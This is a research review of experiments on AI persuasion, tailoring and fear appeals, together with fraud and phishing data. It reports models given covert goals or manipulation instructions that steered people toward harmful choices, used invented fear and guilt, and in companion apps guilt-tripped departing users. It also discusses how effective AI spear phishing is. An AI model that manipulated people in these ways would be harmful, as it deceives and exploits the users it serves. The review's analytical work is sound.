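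In the second experiment, with 219 people, Xu and colleagues told the model which features every version had to mention. Matching then worked for nearly every combination of product and trait, with effects of about d = 0.3 to 0.45. In a third experiment on five other topics, matching worked in 16 of 18 tests.

These effects measure how much the preference for one version over the other differed between high-trait and low-trait people, not how much either version would gain over a good generic message. Participants also read both versions side by side and reported their reactions, which makes small wording differences easier to notice than in an inbox. Xu and colleagues did not test neuroticism.

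Some messages were better for almost everyone. People generally preferred an outgoing message about a music festival, whether or not they were outgoing themselves, and this general preference (up to d = 0.74) was larger than most of the matching effects. A persuader who finds the best style for a topic may therefore gain little more by learning about each reader.

In a fear appeal, the recommended action and the reasons to think it will work presumably correspond to a smartwatch's practical functions. In earlier experiments, fear appeals with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of those without one. If a model's message focuses on a person's particular fear and leaves out what to do about it, tailoring could make the warning less effective. This is a guess from these results, but it would be easy to test.

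### The cost of false personalisation

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg tested the effect of messages tailored to someone other than the reader. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, three written by humans and three by GPT-4.5. Each set of three had one generic post, one tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to a person with the opposite profile. For example, a young, religious, left-wing woman might see a post written for an older, non-religious, right-wing man. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

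In the first experiment, falsely personalised posts reduced donations, while correctly personalised ones had no significant advantage over generic ones. In the second, correctly personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, about a quarter of a cent more than generic posts, which received 11.1%. Falsely personalised posts received almost the same as generic ones, at 11.0%.

The ratings in the second experiment suggest the opposite. On a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, GPT-4.5's generic posts scored 4.94, its correctly personalised posts 4.93 and its falsely personalised posts 4.55. Human-written posts showed no reliable difference. Perhaps the model relied more on the profile than human writers did, which would make its mistakes more obvious.

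The two measures give a persuader contradictory advice:

1. In donations, a correct guess gained 2.6 points and a wrong one lost 0.1, so tailoring would pay if the guess were right more than 0.1/2.7, or about 4%, of the time.
2. In ratings, a correct guess gained nothing and a wrong one lost 0.39, so tailoring would never pay.

Donations are closer to compliance, which favours the first answer. But the donation figures combine human and AI posts, and donating meant giving up only a few cents of the researchers' money. The conflict with the first experiment is another reason not to rely on the 4%.

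The false profiles were also wrong in nearly every respect. A real system would more often get one or two things wrong, and most people would probably mind that less. However, getting a reader's fears wrong might be worse than getting their demographic group wrong if it revealed that the sender had been guessing about their private life. None of these experiments tested the effect of getting fears wrong.

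### AI against expert persuaders

Language models can be highly persuasive without a personal profile of the reader. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 people and found virtually no difference in persuasiveness between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). Only Salvi's study included a personalised condition, and several of the others used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

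Newer models do better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with increasingly skilled humans. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, supported the work. The four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations. Three tested political opinions, and the fourth tested donations. The humans could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

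| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over uncoached debaters was 6.0 points in a second analysis that combined two of the experiments. The coached debaters had practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts after coaching, but the improvement in their results could have been due to chance.

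The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, from −1.7 to 1.6). Normally it answered almost instantly, with 294 words per message, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Speed and length changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Across the different groups of humans and AI models, though, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved.

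This is only partly reassuring, because a slowed-down model still matched some of the best debaters in the world, and one operator can run thousands of copies. Fraudsters who send short texts would lose the advantage of producing more text but keep that level of skill.

The fourth experiment measured something closer to compliance. People talked either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Much of the AI's advantage came from people giving larger amounts, since the share who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

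The researchers instructed the AI to explain what a donation achieves, which amounts to an appeal to response efficacy. People also rated the AI much higher than the canvassers at helping them form a concrete plan to give. In Leventhal's 1965 experiment, a specific plan led more students to get a tetanus shot. A fear appeal could use both methods, but the donation experiment does not show whether they would work as well after a frightening message.

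Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that more claims might persuade people better partly because a long list is more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. If so, making many claims partly replaces tailoring, because a model that makes 37 claims depends less on choosing the right one in advance. Knowing the person should then help most in short messages, which have room for only one or two points. None of these experiments tested personalisation with the model limited to messages of the length people write.

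## Experiments in which language models appeal to fear

The personalisation experiments reveal little about fear because few of the models in them used appeals to fear. Google DeepMind's study of manipulation is more relevant because Akbulut and colleagues told a model to use such appeals, among other cues. Other researchers have had models write threatening messages for smokers or steer people towards bad purchases.

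### A model with instructions to manipulate

The DeepMind study used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the policy experiments, people rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one more powerful and the other less likely to have side effects.

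The study randomly assigned people to talk with the version told to manipulate, talk with the version that had only a covert goal, or read static cards. The cards also favoured one side, so comparing the conversations with them is a harder test than comparing the conversations with nothing.

People could then act on their decision, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign group, invest or try a supplement. They learned only at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious. The percentages below come from the study's counts of participants. "Changed sides" refers to people who started out opposed to the view that the model or cards promoted.

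| Outcome | Static cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

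Conversations changed opinions on policy and investments much more than the cards did, but they had less effect on what people did with their money. In the policy experiments, the rise in donations from 12% to 15% could be due to chance. Part of the rise in signatures follows automatically from the change in opinions, because the researchers offered people a petition for the side they had ended up on and counted only signatures that served the model's goal.

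Akbulut and colleagues also found large differences between India and the other two countries. Indian participants were more willing to commit money in the policy and health experiments, though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. These results combine people who talked with the model and people who read the cards, so they don't show that AI manipulates people more easily in one country than in another.

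### More manipulation, similar results

Another language model checked the policy conversations for the eight manipulative cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model with only a covert goal. In both cases, the three most frequent cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attempts to turn people against an out-group. A model with a goal may therefore appeal to fear without being told to.

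The judge was supposed to count an appeal to fear only if it exaggerated or invented a danger, so the results on fear don't cover honest warnings.

People were randomly assigned to one of the two versions of the model, so comparing the versions is a fair test of what the instruction to manipulate adds. In the policy experiments, the two versions persuaded almost the same share of people to give up part of their bonus (odds ratio 1.01, 95% interval about 0.80 to 1.26). If 14.6% of people would donate after talking with the less manipulative version, between 12% and 18% could donate after talking with the other. That rules out a large effect on donations, but not a gain of two or three percentage points.

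This is only a weak test of fear, though, because fear was just one of eight cues. The two groups' experiences also overlapped. If a conversation had five replies and the cues were scattered among them at random, the share of conversations with at least one cue would be:

- Told to manipulate: 1 − 0.697⁵ = 84%
- Covert goal only: 1 − 0.912⁵ = 37%

Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both shares. Many people who talked with the manipulative version may never have seen an appeal to fear, and some who talked with the other version did see one.

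The instruction to manipulate made more difference in the health experiments. With it, 55% of people changed sides, compared with 41% without it. Among people who already leaned towards the model's choice, the share whose preference grew much stronger rose from 50% to 59%. These results are the study's best evidence that manipulation works, and a supplement's side effects are an obvious subject for a frightening message.

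But the researchers did not count cues in the health conversations, so fear may have played no part in the result. They suggest that built-in safeguards made the model less engaging on health. People rated the version with only a covert goal 2.78 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 3.32 for the manipulative version. The instruction to manipulate may have just made the model better at conversation. The instruction also made no clear difference to how many people paid for a trial.

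### Why appeals to fear went with less persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether particular cues were associated with particular outcomes in the policy conversations. Appeals to fear correlated negatively with changes in belief or behaviour. This result comes from a corrected analysis, which the team made after releasing the first version of the paper.

It is tempting to conclude that fear backfires. But the researchers randomised only the model's instructions, and the model itself decided when to use fear. It read each reply before writing the next message, so it may have turned to fear when someone was hard to convince. In that case fear could help the model and still appear to hurt it, as an invented example shows:

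| | 100 receptive people | 100 resistant people |
|---|---|---|
| Would change their minds without an appeal to fear | 50% | 10% |
| Would change their minds with one | 55% | 15% |
| Number the model tries to frighten | 20 | 60 |

Here a fear appeal makes everyone five percentage points more likely to change their minds. Of the 80 people who receive one, 11 receptive and 9 resistant people change their minds, or 25%. Of the 120 who receive none, 40 receptive and 4 resistant people change their minds, or 37%. Anyone who compared only these two percentages would conclude that fear appeals had lowered the rate by 12 points.

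The model's use of cues may depend on who it is talking to. When a language model played the participant, sometimes with instructions to resist, the manipulative version used cues in 64.5% of its replies and the version with only a covert goal in 22.3%, more than twice as often as with real people. Resistance may not explain the increase, because the researchers could also instruct the model to behave more aggressively when no real participants would read the conversations.

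The correlation could also be due to chance. With eight cues and four outcomes there are 32 correlations to test, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. One or two would probably look significant even if no cue had any effect.

The judge was also unreliable on difficult cases. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but matched human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Random mistakes like these usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, so they are unlikely to explain the negative result. They also make it harder to know which sentences the judge treated as appeals to fear.

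### Guilt in conversations about charity

Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, found a similar correlation for guilt, and their data also show when persuaders used it. They analysed 1,017 online conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. Language models only labelled the tactics afterwards.

In the 104 conversations where the persuader tried to make the other person feel guilty, 32.7% of people donated, compared with 56.0% in the rest. Guilt was the only one of 22 tactics with a significantly lower donation rate. But the rate depended heavily on when the persuader first used it:

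| First appeal to guilt | Conversations | Share who donated |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Middle | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |
| Never | 913 | 56.0% |

We would expect this if persuaders often use guilt as a last resort, after the other person has shown reluctance. Early appeals are a better test, because the persuader knows less about how the conversation will go. After an early appeal, the donation rate was ten percentage points lower than in conversations without guilt, but the 95% interval runs from about 26 points lower to 6 points higher. Guilt may well reduce donations somewhat, though probably by less than the overall figures suggest.

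Petrova and colleagues also adjusted for how positive and interested the other person seemed, which changed the odds ratio for guilt from 0.38, based on the raw percentages, to 0.60 (0.37 to 0.95). Even the adjusted figure is hard to interpret, because the researchers measured people's mood during the conversation, so guilt may have caused some of the bad mood they adjusted for. They may also have missed signs of reluctance that the persuader could see.

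Persuaders rarely used fear: the main labelling model found it in 73 of 10,600 messages. Replies to these messages were less positive than average, and 22% were negative, compared with 27% after appeals to guilt. People may dislike being frightened and still give money, so these reactions are weak evidence about compliance.

### A threatening message for smokers

A more direct way to test fear is to have a model write a frightening message and randomly choose who reads it. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers at George Mason University asked ChatGPT 3.5 to write about five lesser-known effects of smoking, including blindness, hip fractures and gum disease, in either a serious or a humorous tone. Each of 480 American smokers read one of these texts or an essay about how tobacco grows.

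The serious texts frightened people a little more than the humorous ones. Average fear was 2.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.05 for the humorous texts (d of about 0.33). The serious texts also made people think they were more likely to suffer the five effects (d of about 0.28). But none of the texts made people significantly more likely to say they would quit.

The experiment was too small to show that threats have no effect on intentions. With about 96 people in each of the five groups, a comparison between the serious texts and the tobacco essay would reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.35 or larger. In Tannenbaum's meta-analysis, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31 on intentions, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of average size.

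Smokers may also have needed advice on how to quit, which the published example of the message doesn't give. It does explain that quitting protects the eyes and bones, which supports response efficacy. The researchers mention low self-efficacy as a possible reason for the result. This would fit the earlier experiments, in which fear had little effect on people who doubted they could follow the advice.

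Readers argued less with the serious texts than with the humorous ones. The researchers suggest that people found it hard to dispute effects they had not heard of, and that some may have thought the jokes inappropriate. People felt that their freedom was more threatened after reading any of the smoking texts than after reading the tobacco essay, but the serious texts were no worse than the humorous ones. This suggests that smokers mainly resented the advice to quit, whatever its tone.

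None of these texts was tailored. Everyone who read about smoking, including women, read about all five effects, one of which was erectile dysfunction. A model with information about each reader could at least have left that effect out for women, and might have identified the danger that mattered most to each reader.

### A covert goal with and without a list of tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) also tested whether instructing a model to manipulate people has any effect beyond that of giving it a covert goal. They gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, each with one good solution and three harmful ones. For the tracker, the harmful options included a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist and one with a subscription that would eventually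 exceed the budget.

People discussed each problem with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help them. The other two were told they would earn points for steering people towards a harmful option, and one of these was also given a list of established manipulation tactics.

| Version | Moved to a harmful option: purchases | Moved to a harmful option: emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
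| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Covert goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Covert goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The covert goal had a large effect, while the list made almost no difference. But the experiment was small, so for purchases the list's effect could have been anywhere from a 14-point reduction in harmful choices to an 11-point increase. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats each person's three decisions as if they came from different people.

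These results are weak evidence about fear, because the list of tactics did not include it. The model seldom used the closest tactics, creating urgency (3.0% of its replies about purchases) and inducing guilt (2.4%). It far more often described how happy an option would make the person, in 30% of replies about purchases and 46% of replies about emotional problems. Perhaps training it to be pleasant made it less likely to say upsetting things. Gemini, by contrast, often used fear, but in arguments about public policy, where warnings fit naturally.

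The list may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In comments on the purchase conversations, 11 of 38 people who talked with the version that had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 5 of 38 for the version without it and none for the neutral version. The difference between 11 and 5 could be due to chance. If it is real, adding obvious tactics risks making people suspicious without making them more likely to comply.

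The choices were also hypothetical, so people lost nothing by choosing badly, and they might have been more careful with their own money. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people with mental or physical illnesses to avoid harming them. That was right, but it probably removed some of the people a tailored fear appeal would affect most.

### Whether the danger has to be real

None of these experiments directly compared how well invented and real dangers persuade people, but the DeepMind study provides indirect evidence. The researchers told the version given only a covert goal not to invent misinformation or deceive. On policy and investments, it still persuaded people almost as well as the manipulative version, so the ban on deception made little difference there.

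The version instructed to be honest still used a manipulative cue in 8.8% of its replies on policy, so the instruction reduced manipulation but did not eliminate it. The study defines an appeal to fear, one of these cues, as exaggerating or inventing a danger. Honesty was also not the only difference between the two versions, since only one was instructed to use the cues.

Other evidence suggests that people often don't penalise a model for inaccuracy. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive instruction also made some models' claims less accurate. The 1974 experiment on a fictitious drug suggests that the same holds for appeals to fear.

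But experiments make invented claims unusually hard to check. Akbulut and colleagues prevented participants from leaving the browser window, partly so they would not discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. Outside the laboratory, someone who hears that a thief is emptying their account can ring the bank. An invented danger is therefore at a disadvantage there, unless the persuader can stop people from checking or make them act first.

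### Whether people resist a machine less

People might resist a frightening message less if it comes from a machine. They may assume that software has no motive of its own, or feel less need to defend themselves in front of it. But they might also trust it less than they would trust a doctor.

The smoking experiment tested part of this by telling some readers that AI had created the campaign and others that experts and creative writers had, although ChatGPT had written every text. Readers found the supposed experts more credible (d of about 0.29), but the label made no significant difference to how much they argued with the message, how frightened they were or whether they intended to quit. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that people resist a message less when they think AI wrote it, at least when they read a single text.

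Earlier research is mixed. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that Karinshak and colleagues found people rated GPT-3's vaccination messages more highly than official ones when they didn't know the source, but preferred the official messages when they did. A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. Much of this research is older than the models that now beat expert persuaders.

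In conversation, it may matter more whether people notice that the AI is pursuing a goal, and they mostly seem not to. In Sabour's purchase experiments, 87% of people found the version with only a covert goal helpful. In the DeepMind policy experiments, people rated the manipulative version 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness and the other version 4.25. They rated the manipulative version slightly less balanced (3.50 vs. 3.70), so some may have sensed the pressure. Still, a friendly assistant may arouse little reactance.

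### Who is easier to persuade

A system that chose its targets would need to know who is most likely to comply, and these studies offer no evidence that anxious people are more susceptible to fear appeals. Sabour and colleagues measured emotional stability, roughly the opposite of neuroticism, and found no link with harmful choices about either purchases or emotional problems. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful choices about purchases, but the researchers did not test whether any trait made people more responsive to the manipulative versions in particular.

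*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italians for longer, through four weekly conversations with one of four models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Afterwards, participants reported how much the conversation had changed their views and how strongly they still held their original position.

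People reported more change if they trusted language models more, were more agreeable and extraverted, or enjoyed thinking hard. But most people's conviction in their original position barely changed over the four weeks. Those who trusted the models may have been more likely to credit them with influence they did not have. The study also had no comparison group that went without the conversations, so it can't establish how much the models persuaded anyone, and the "only" in its title is too strong.

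Carrillo and colleagues measured fear and seven other emotions in the wording of the conversations. Emotional wording predicted people's answers less well than their age, trust and personality did. In the models' wording, the researchers single out only disgust as linked to opinion change, and only in conversations with OpenAI's model. These models had no instructions to frighten anyone, so the study provides little evidence about what deliberate fear appeals would do.

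The most useful result for a persuader may be that people were consistent in how much they reported changing their opinions. Everything the researchers had measured about people and their conversations explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. Accounting for how much each person usually reported changing raised this to 55%. A chatbot that talks with the same person every week could therefore learn more from how they responded last time than from a personality questionnaire.

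## Fear-based persuasion outside the laboratory

People who take part in an experiment on persuasion have agreed to read the message, and they risk at most a small bonus. Outside the laboratory, people can hang up, delete the email or ring their bank, and those who comply may lose their savings. The evidence on how they respond comes from fraud complaints, mock scams that researchers ran on unsuspecting people, and reports about advertisers and app companies. Hardly any of it compares a frightening message with a calm one, so it is more useful for estimating how often people comply than how much fear contributes.

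### Scams that rely on fright

In a family-emergency scam, the caller poses as a relative in trouble, and voice cloning now lets fraudsters imitate a particular grandchild. In government impersonation, a supposed official tells the target that they owe money or are under investigation. India has an elaborate version called "digital arrest", a procedure that does not exist in Indian law. According to *Digital arrest* (Ashish, 2026), written by an Indian police officer, the caller claims that the victim's bank account or a parcel in their name is linked to a serious crime, keeps them on a video call, forbids them to speak to anyone, and finally asks for a "deposit" or "bail money".

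The US figures below come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's online crime centre. The Indian figures come from the Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026), an article on what the government told the Supreme Court.

| Type of scam | Period | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation, US | 2025 | 32,424 | $798 million |
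| Government impersonation, US, where the complaint mentions AI | 2025 | 260 | $7 million |
| Family emergencies with a likely use of AI, US | 2025 | No separate count | Over $5 million |
| Fake technical or customer support, US | 2025 | 47,794 | $2.1 billion |
| Investment fraud, US | 2025 | 72,984 | $8.6 billion |
| Investment fraud, US, where the complaint mentions AI | 2025 | 4,356 | $632 million |
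| Digital arrest, India | January to August 2026 | Over 21,900 | Over ₹647 crore |

A crore is ten million, so ₹647 crore is about $72 million at ₹90 to the dollar. That averages roughly ₹295,000 per complaint. Digital arrest accounts for a small part of India's cyber fraud losses. *Citizens Lost Over ₹52,976 Crore To Cyber Frauds In 6 Years* (Sharma, 2026) reports that officials attribute nearly 8% of the six-year total to it.

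Fear-based fraud is also less lucrative than some other kinds in the American figures. Investment scams, which mostly work by promising profits, cost victims more than ten times as much as government impersonation. Some investment scams add fear near the end, when the scammers tell victims who try to withdraw their money that they must first pay taxes and fees.

Recorded losses from cloned voices are tiny, despite heavy press coverage. Complaints that mention AI also account for a smaller share of losses from frightening scams than from tempting ones (under 1% for government impersonation, compared with 7% for investment fraud). Fraudsters may find AI more useful for building trust over weeks than for a short, alarming phone call, or victims may notice it more easily in a fake celebrity video than in a voice on the phone. The FBI believes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved.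 It did not track AI-related complaints in earlier years, so trends can't be measured yet.

Government impersonation scams against older people are growing fast. Between 2024 and 2025, complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 4,521 to 8,628, and their losses rose from $208 million to $413 million. The 260 complaints that mention AI, from people of all ages, are far too few to account for these increases.

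The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, separately counted $3.5 billion in reported losses to all kinds of imposter in 2025, including about $920 million to government impersonators. Some of the costliest scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and persuade people to move their money to "protect" it. They present a danger followed at once by an action that seems easy and effective, the combination that did best in experiments on fear appeals. Adding the two agencies' totals could count the same loss twice, because the FTC also collects reports from other government bodies.

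These totals also combine false warnings, such as fake bank alerts, with threats of arrest. The records do not include what the fraudster knew about the victim. A caller who imitates someone's grandson has tailored the call, but mainly by choosing a person the victim loves, and the same worry about a grandchild would fit almost any grandparent.

### How many targets comply

Complaint records don't show what share of targets comply with a scam, because most people who ignore one never report it. Roughly four in five of those who complained about imposter scams in 2025 had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700 (Quartz, 2026). The one in five who lost money could represent a much smaller share of everyone targeted. Suppose a million people get a fake text about a road toll and 2,000 of them pay. If 500 of those who paid and 2,000 of those who didn't then file a report, 20%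 of the reports mention a loss, although only 0.2% of the targets complied.

Among people who reported any type of fraud to the FTC, the share who said they had lost money rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024. This increase is hard to interpret for the same reason. Scams may have become more effective, or people who lost nothing may have reported them less often.

A better figure comes from a mock scam that frightened people on purpose. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, invented a US government agency and contacted 644 older people around Chicago, with an average age of 86. Letters, emails and phone calls warned them of suspicious activity on a file connected with their Social Security and Medicare benefits. A live agent then asked them to confirm personal details. The rate of compliance depends heavily on whom one counts:

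- Of all 644 people, 106 (16.4%) either talked to the agent without scepticism or gave information. About 12% of the 644 gave personal information, and close to 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.
- Of the 203 who answered the phone or called in, those same 106 make up 52%.
- Of the 223 who got an email, 8 (3.6%) clicked the link.

The last four digits are probably closest to what a thief would want, so 5% is a more cautious figure than 16.4%. Yu and colleagues think their numbers are too low, since real fraudsters impersonate agencies people have heard of. But nobody asked the participants for money, which should have made it easier for them to comply. They also belonged to a long-running health study and may have been more used than most people to answering questions from strangers.

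The experiment had no calm version of the call, so the 16.4% combines the effects of fear, official-sounding authority and politeness. People who complied knew less about scams than the others but did not differ detectably in depressive symptoms, loneliness or trust, so those traits would give a fraudster little help in choosing targets.

### Phishing emails as a field test

Phishing emails try to get people to click a malicious link or reveal a password. Employers often send staff harmless imitations, which gives researchers large samples of people who don't know they are being tested. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed ten such campaigns among more than 19,500 employees of a large US healthcare organisation over eight months. According to SC Magazine UK, 56% clicked at least once, over a quarter at least twice and nearly 10% three times or more. If everyone received all ten emails,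 these shares add up to about 0.56 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.91 clicks per employee, or a click rate of roughly 9% per email. The true average is slightly higher, because a few people clicked more than three times.

Click rates varied widely with the subject of the email. Only about 2% clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. The researchers assigned the lures at random, so the comparison is fair. It suggests that a dull message about something people care about can draw far more clicks than a security notice, which staff have learned to distrust. But a traffic ticket, which is at least mildly alarming, was also among the more convincing lures. The emails differed in many other ways, so the trial does not isolate the effect of fear.

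In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool for spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person. The tool searched for information about each target, built a profile and wrote a personal email. The profiles were accurate in 88% of cases. 54% of the people who got the tool's emails clicked, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for arbitrary phishing emails.

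An increase in the click rate from 12% to 54% is an odds ratio of 8.6, or a d of about 1.2, far above any effect in the experiments on tailoring. However, only 101 people took part, in four groups. If the groups were equal in size, about 3 of 25 people clicked in one and 13 or 14 of 25 in the other, which gives an interval for d of roughly 0.4 to 2. The difference also includes the effect of everything else that made the arbitrary emails worse, besides their lack of personalisation. A good generic email might have had a click rate well over 12%, as the one about vacation did at the hospital.

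*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which a model wrote emails using public information found by searching for people's email addresses. According to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), the 7,741 targets were employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, and the information included their professional background, activities and interests. The security firm Phishing Tackle reports that the personalised emails got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three cents each.

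If few people clicked on the generic emails, tripling the click rate corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3, or a d of about 0.6. That is hard to reconcile with the political conversations in which personal information added less than half a percentage point. I think the most plausible explanation is that personal details make a phishing email seem genuine. A voter who talks with a chatbot already knows what it is, so the details can only make its arguments fit the voter better.

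An employee who opens an email must first decide whether it is genuine, and a correct detail about their work looks like proof that it is.

A survey of working adults supports this reading. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write phishing emails for 180 Americans at four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. The odds that someone said they would click rose by 28% per level, or by a factor of 2.1 from the lowest level to the highest (1.28³), which is a d of about 0.4. Participants found emails more credible when the details matched their routines, and suspicious when the details were wrong or vague. But they knew that every email was fake, and they only said what they would do. The researchers also left tone and tactics such as urgency to the model, so the survey can't show whether frightening emails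 did better.

None of these trials tailored emails to their readers' fears, largely for ethical reasons. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to judge AI-written emails instead of sending the emails to their intended targets, because a direct test would raise substantial ethical concerns. A test that exploited people's private fears would be even harder to justify.

### Cambridge Analytica and neurotic voters

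The best-known claim about tailored fear in politics comes from Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. In a 2016 talk, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, showed how the company would promote gun rights to people with different personalities. Highly neurotic and conscientious people would see an image of a burglar's hand breaking a window, with a gun presented as insurance. In 2018 Channel 4 News secretly filmed another executive, Mark Turnbull, saying that the company's job was to find people's deep-seated fears.

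These claims were sales pitches, and in 2017 the company's executives conceded to the *New York Times* that they had not used personality profiles in Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The UK Information Commissioner, who regulates the use of personal data, ended an investigation in 2020 and found that the company's methods were mostly well-known techniques using commonly available technology, and that its own staff had doubted how accurate the results were. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the company had deceived Facebook users about the data it collected.

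Both regulators investigated how data was handled, and neither measured whether any advertisement changed a vote. There is good evidence that Cambridge Analytica took the data and boasted about what it could do with it, but none that frightening neurotic voters worked. The field experiments on personality-matched advertisements didn't test this either, because they matched advertisements to extraversion and openness, not neuroticism.

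### Facebook and insecure teenagers

In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook staff in Australia told advertisers that the company could detect when young people, some only 14, felt "insecure", "worthless" or in need of a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. In 2025 a former Facebook executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, told a US Senate committee that the company had noticed when teenage girls deleted selfies and had let advertisers show them beauty products at that moment. The company, now called Meta, denied her account.

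Even if Wynn-Williams is right, her testimony concerns the first step towards a tailored fear appeal, which is detecting a vulnerable moment. It does not show that the company could detect such moments accurately, or that the girls bought more. A face cream advertisement also need not frighten anyone. Still, timing could matter more than wording. Someone who is only occasionally anxious might be much easier to persuade on a bad evening, and a platform that people use all day is well placed to detect when they are having one.

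### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, have been studied in an experiment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly two out of five, the app responded with a manipulative message. Some messages made users feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something they would miss, and a few described physically holding them back. One app, designed for wellbeing, never sent such messages, so companion apps can evidently operate without them.

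The team then randomly assigned American adults to chats that ended with one of these tactics or with a neutral farewell. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People who get a polite goodbye have little reason to write anything more, so the baseline was close to zero and even the largest increase left engagement low. Engagement also overstates compliance, because a user who writes back in irritation to repeat that she is leaving counts as engaged.

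The tactics kept people in the conversation by making them curious or angry, not because they enjoyed it. People also felt manipulated and became more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others, especially when the message was needy or coercive. The same message can therefore produce compliance for a few minutes but backfire over a few months, which should worry a company that depends on subscriptions.

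Hints about missing something worked best, but they are only loosely related to fear appeals. They depict no serious harm and seem to work more through curiosity than fear.

### Why large experimental effects may shrink

After AI beat expert debaters in conversation, the researchers behind the work concluded that the open questions were "how, where, and on whose behalf" people would use this ability (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*). Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, doubts that it will make as much difference as some expect, arguing that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Most of the experiments skip that step by paying people to talk with a chatbot.

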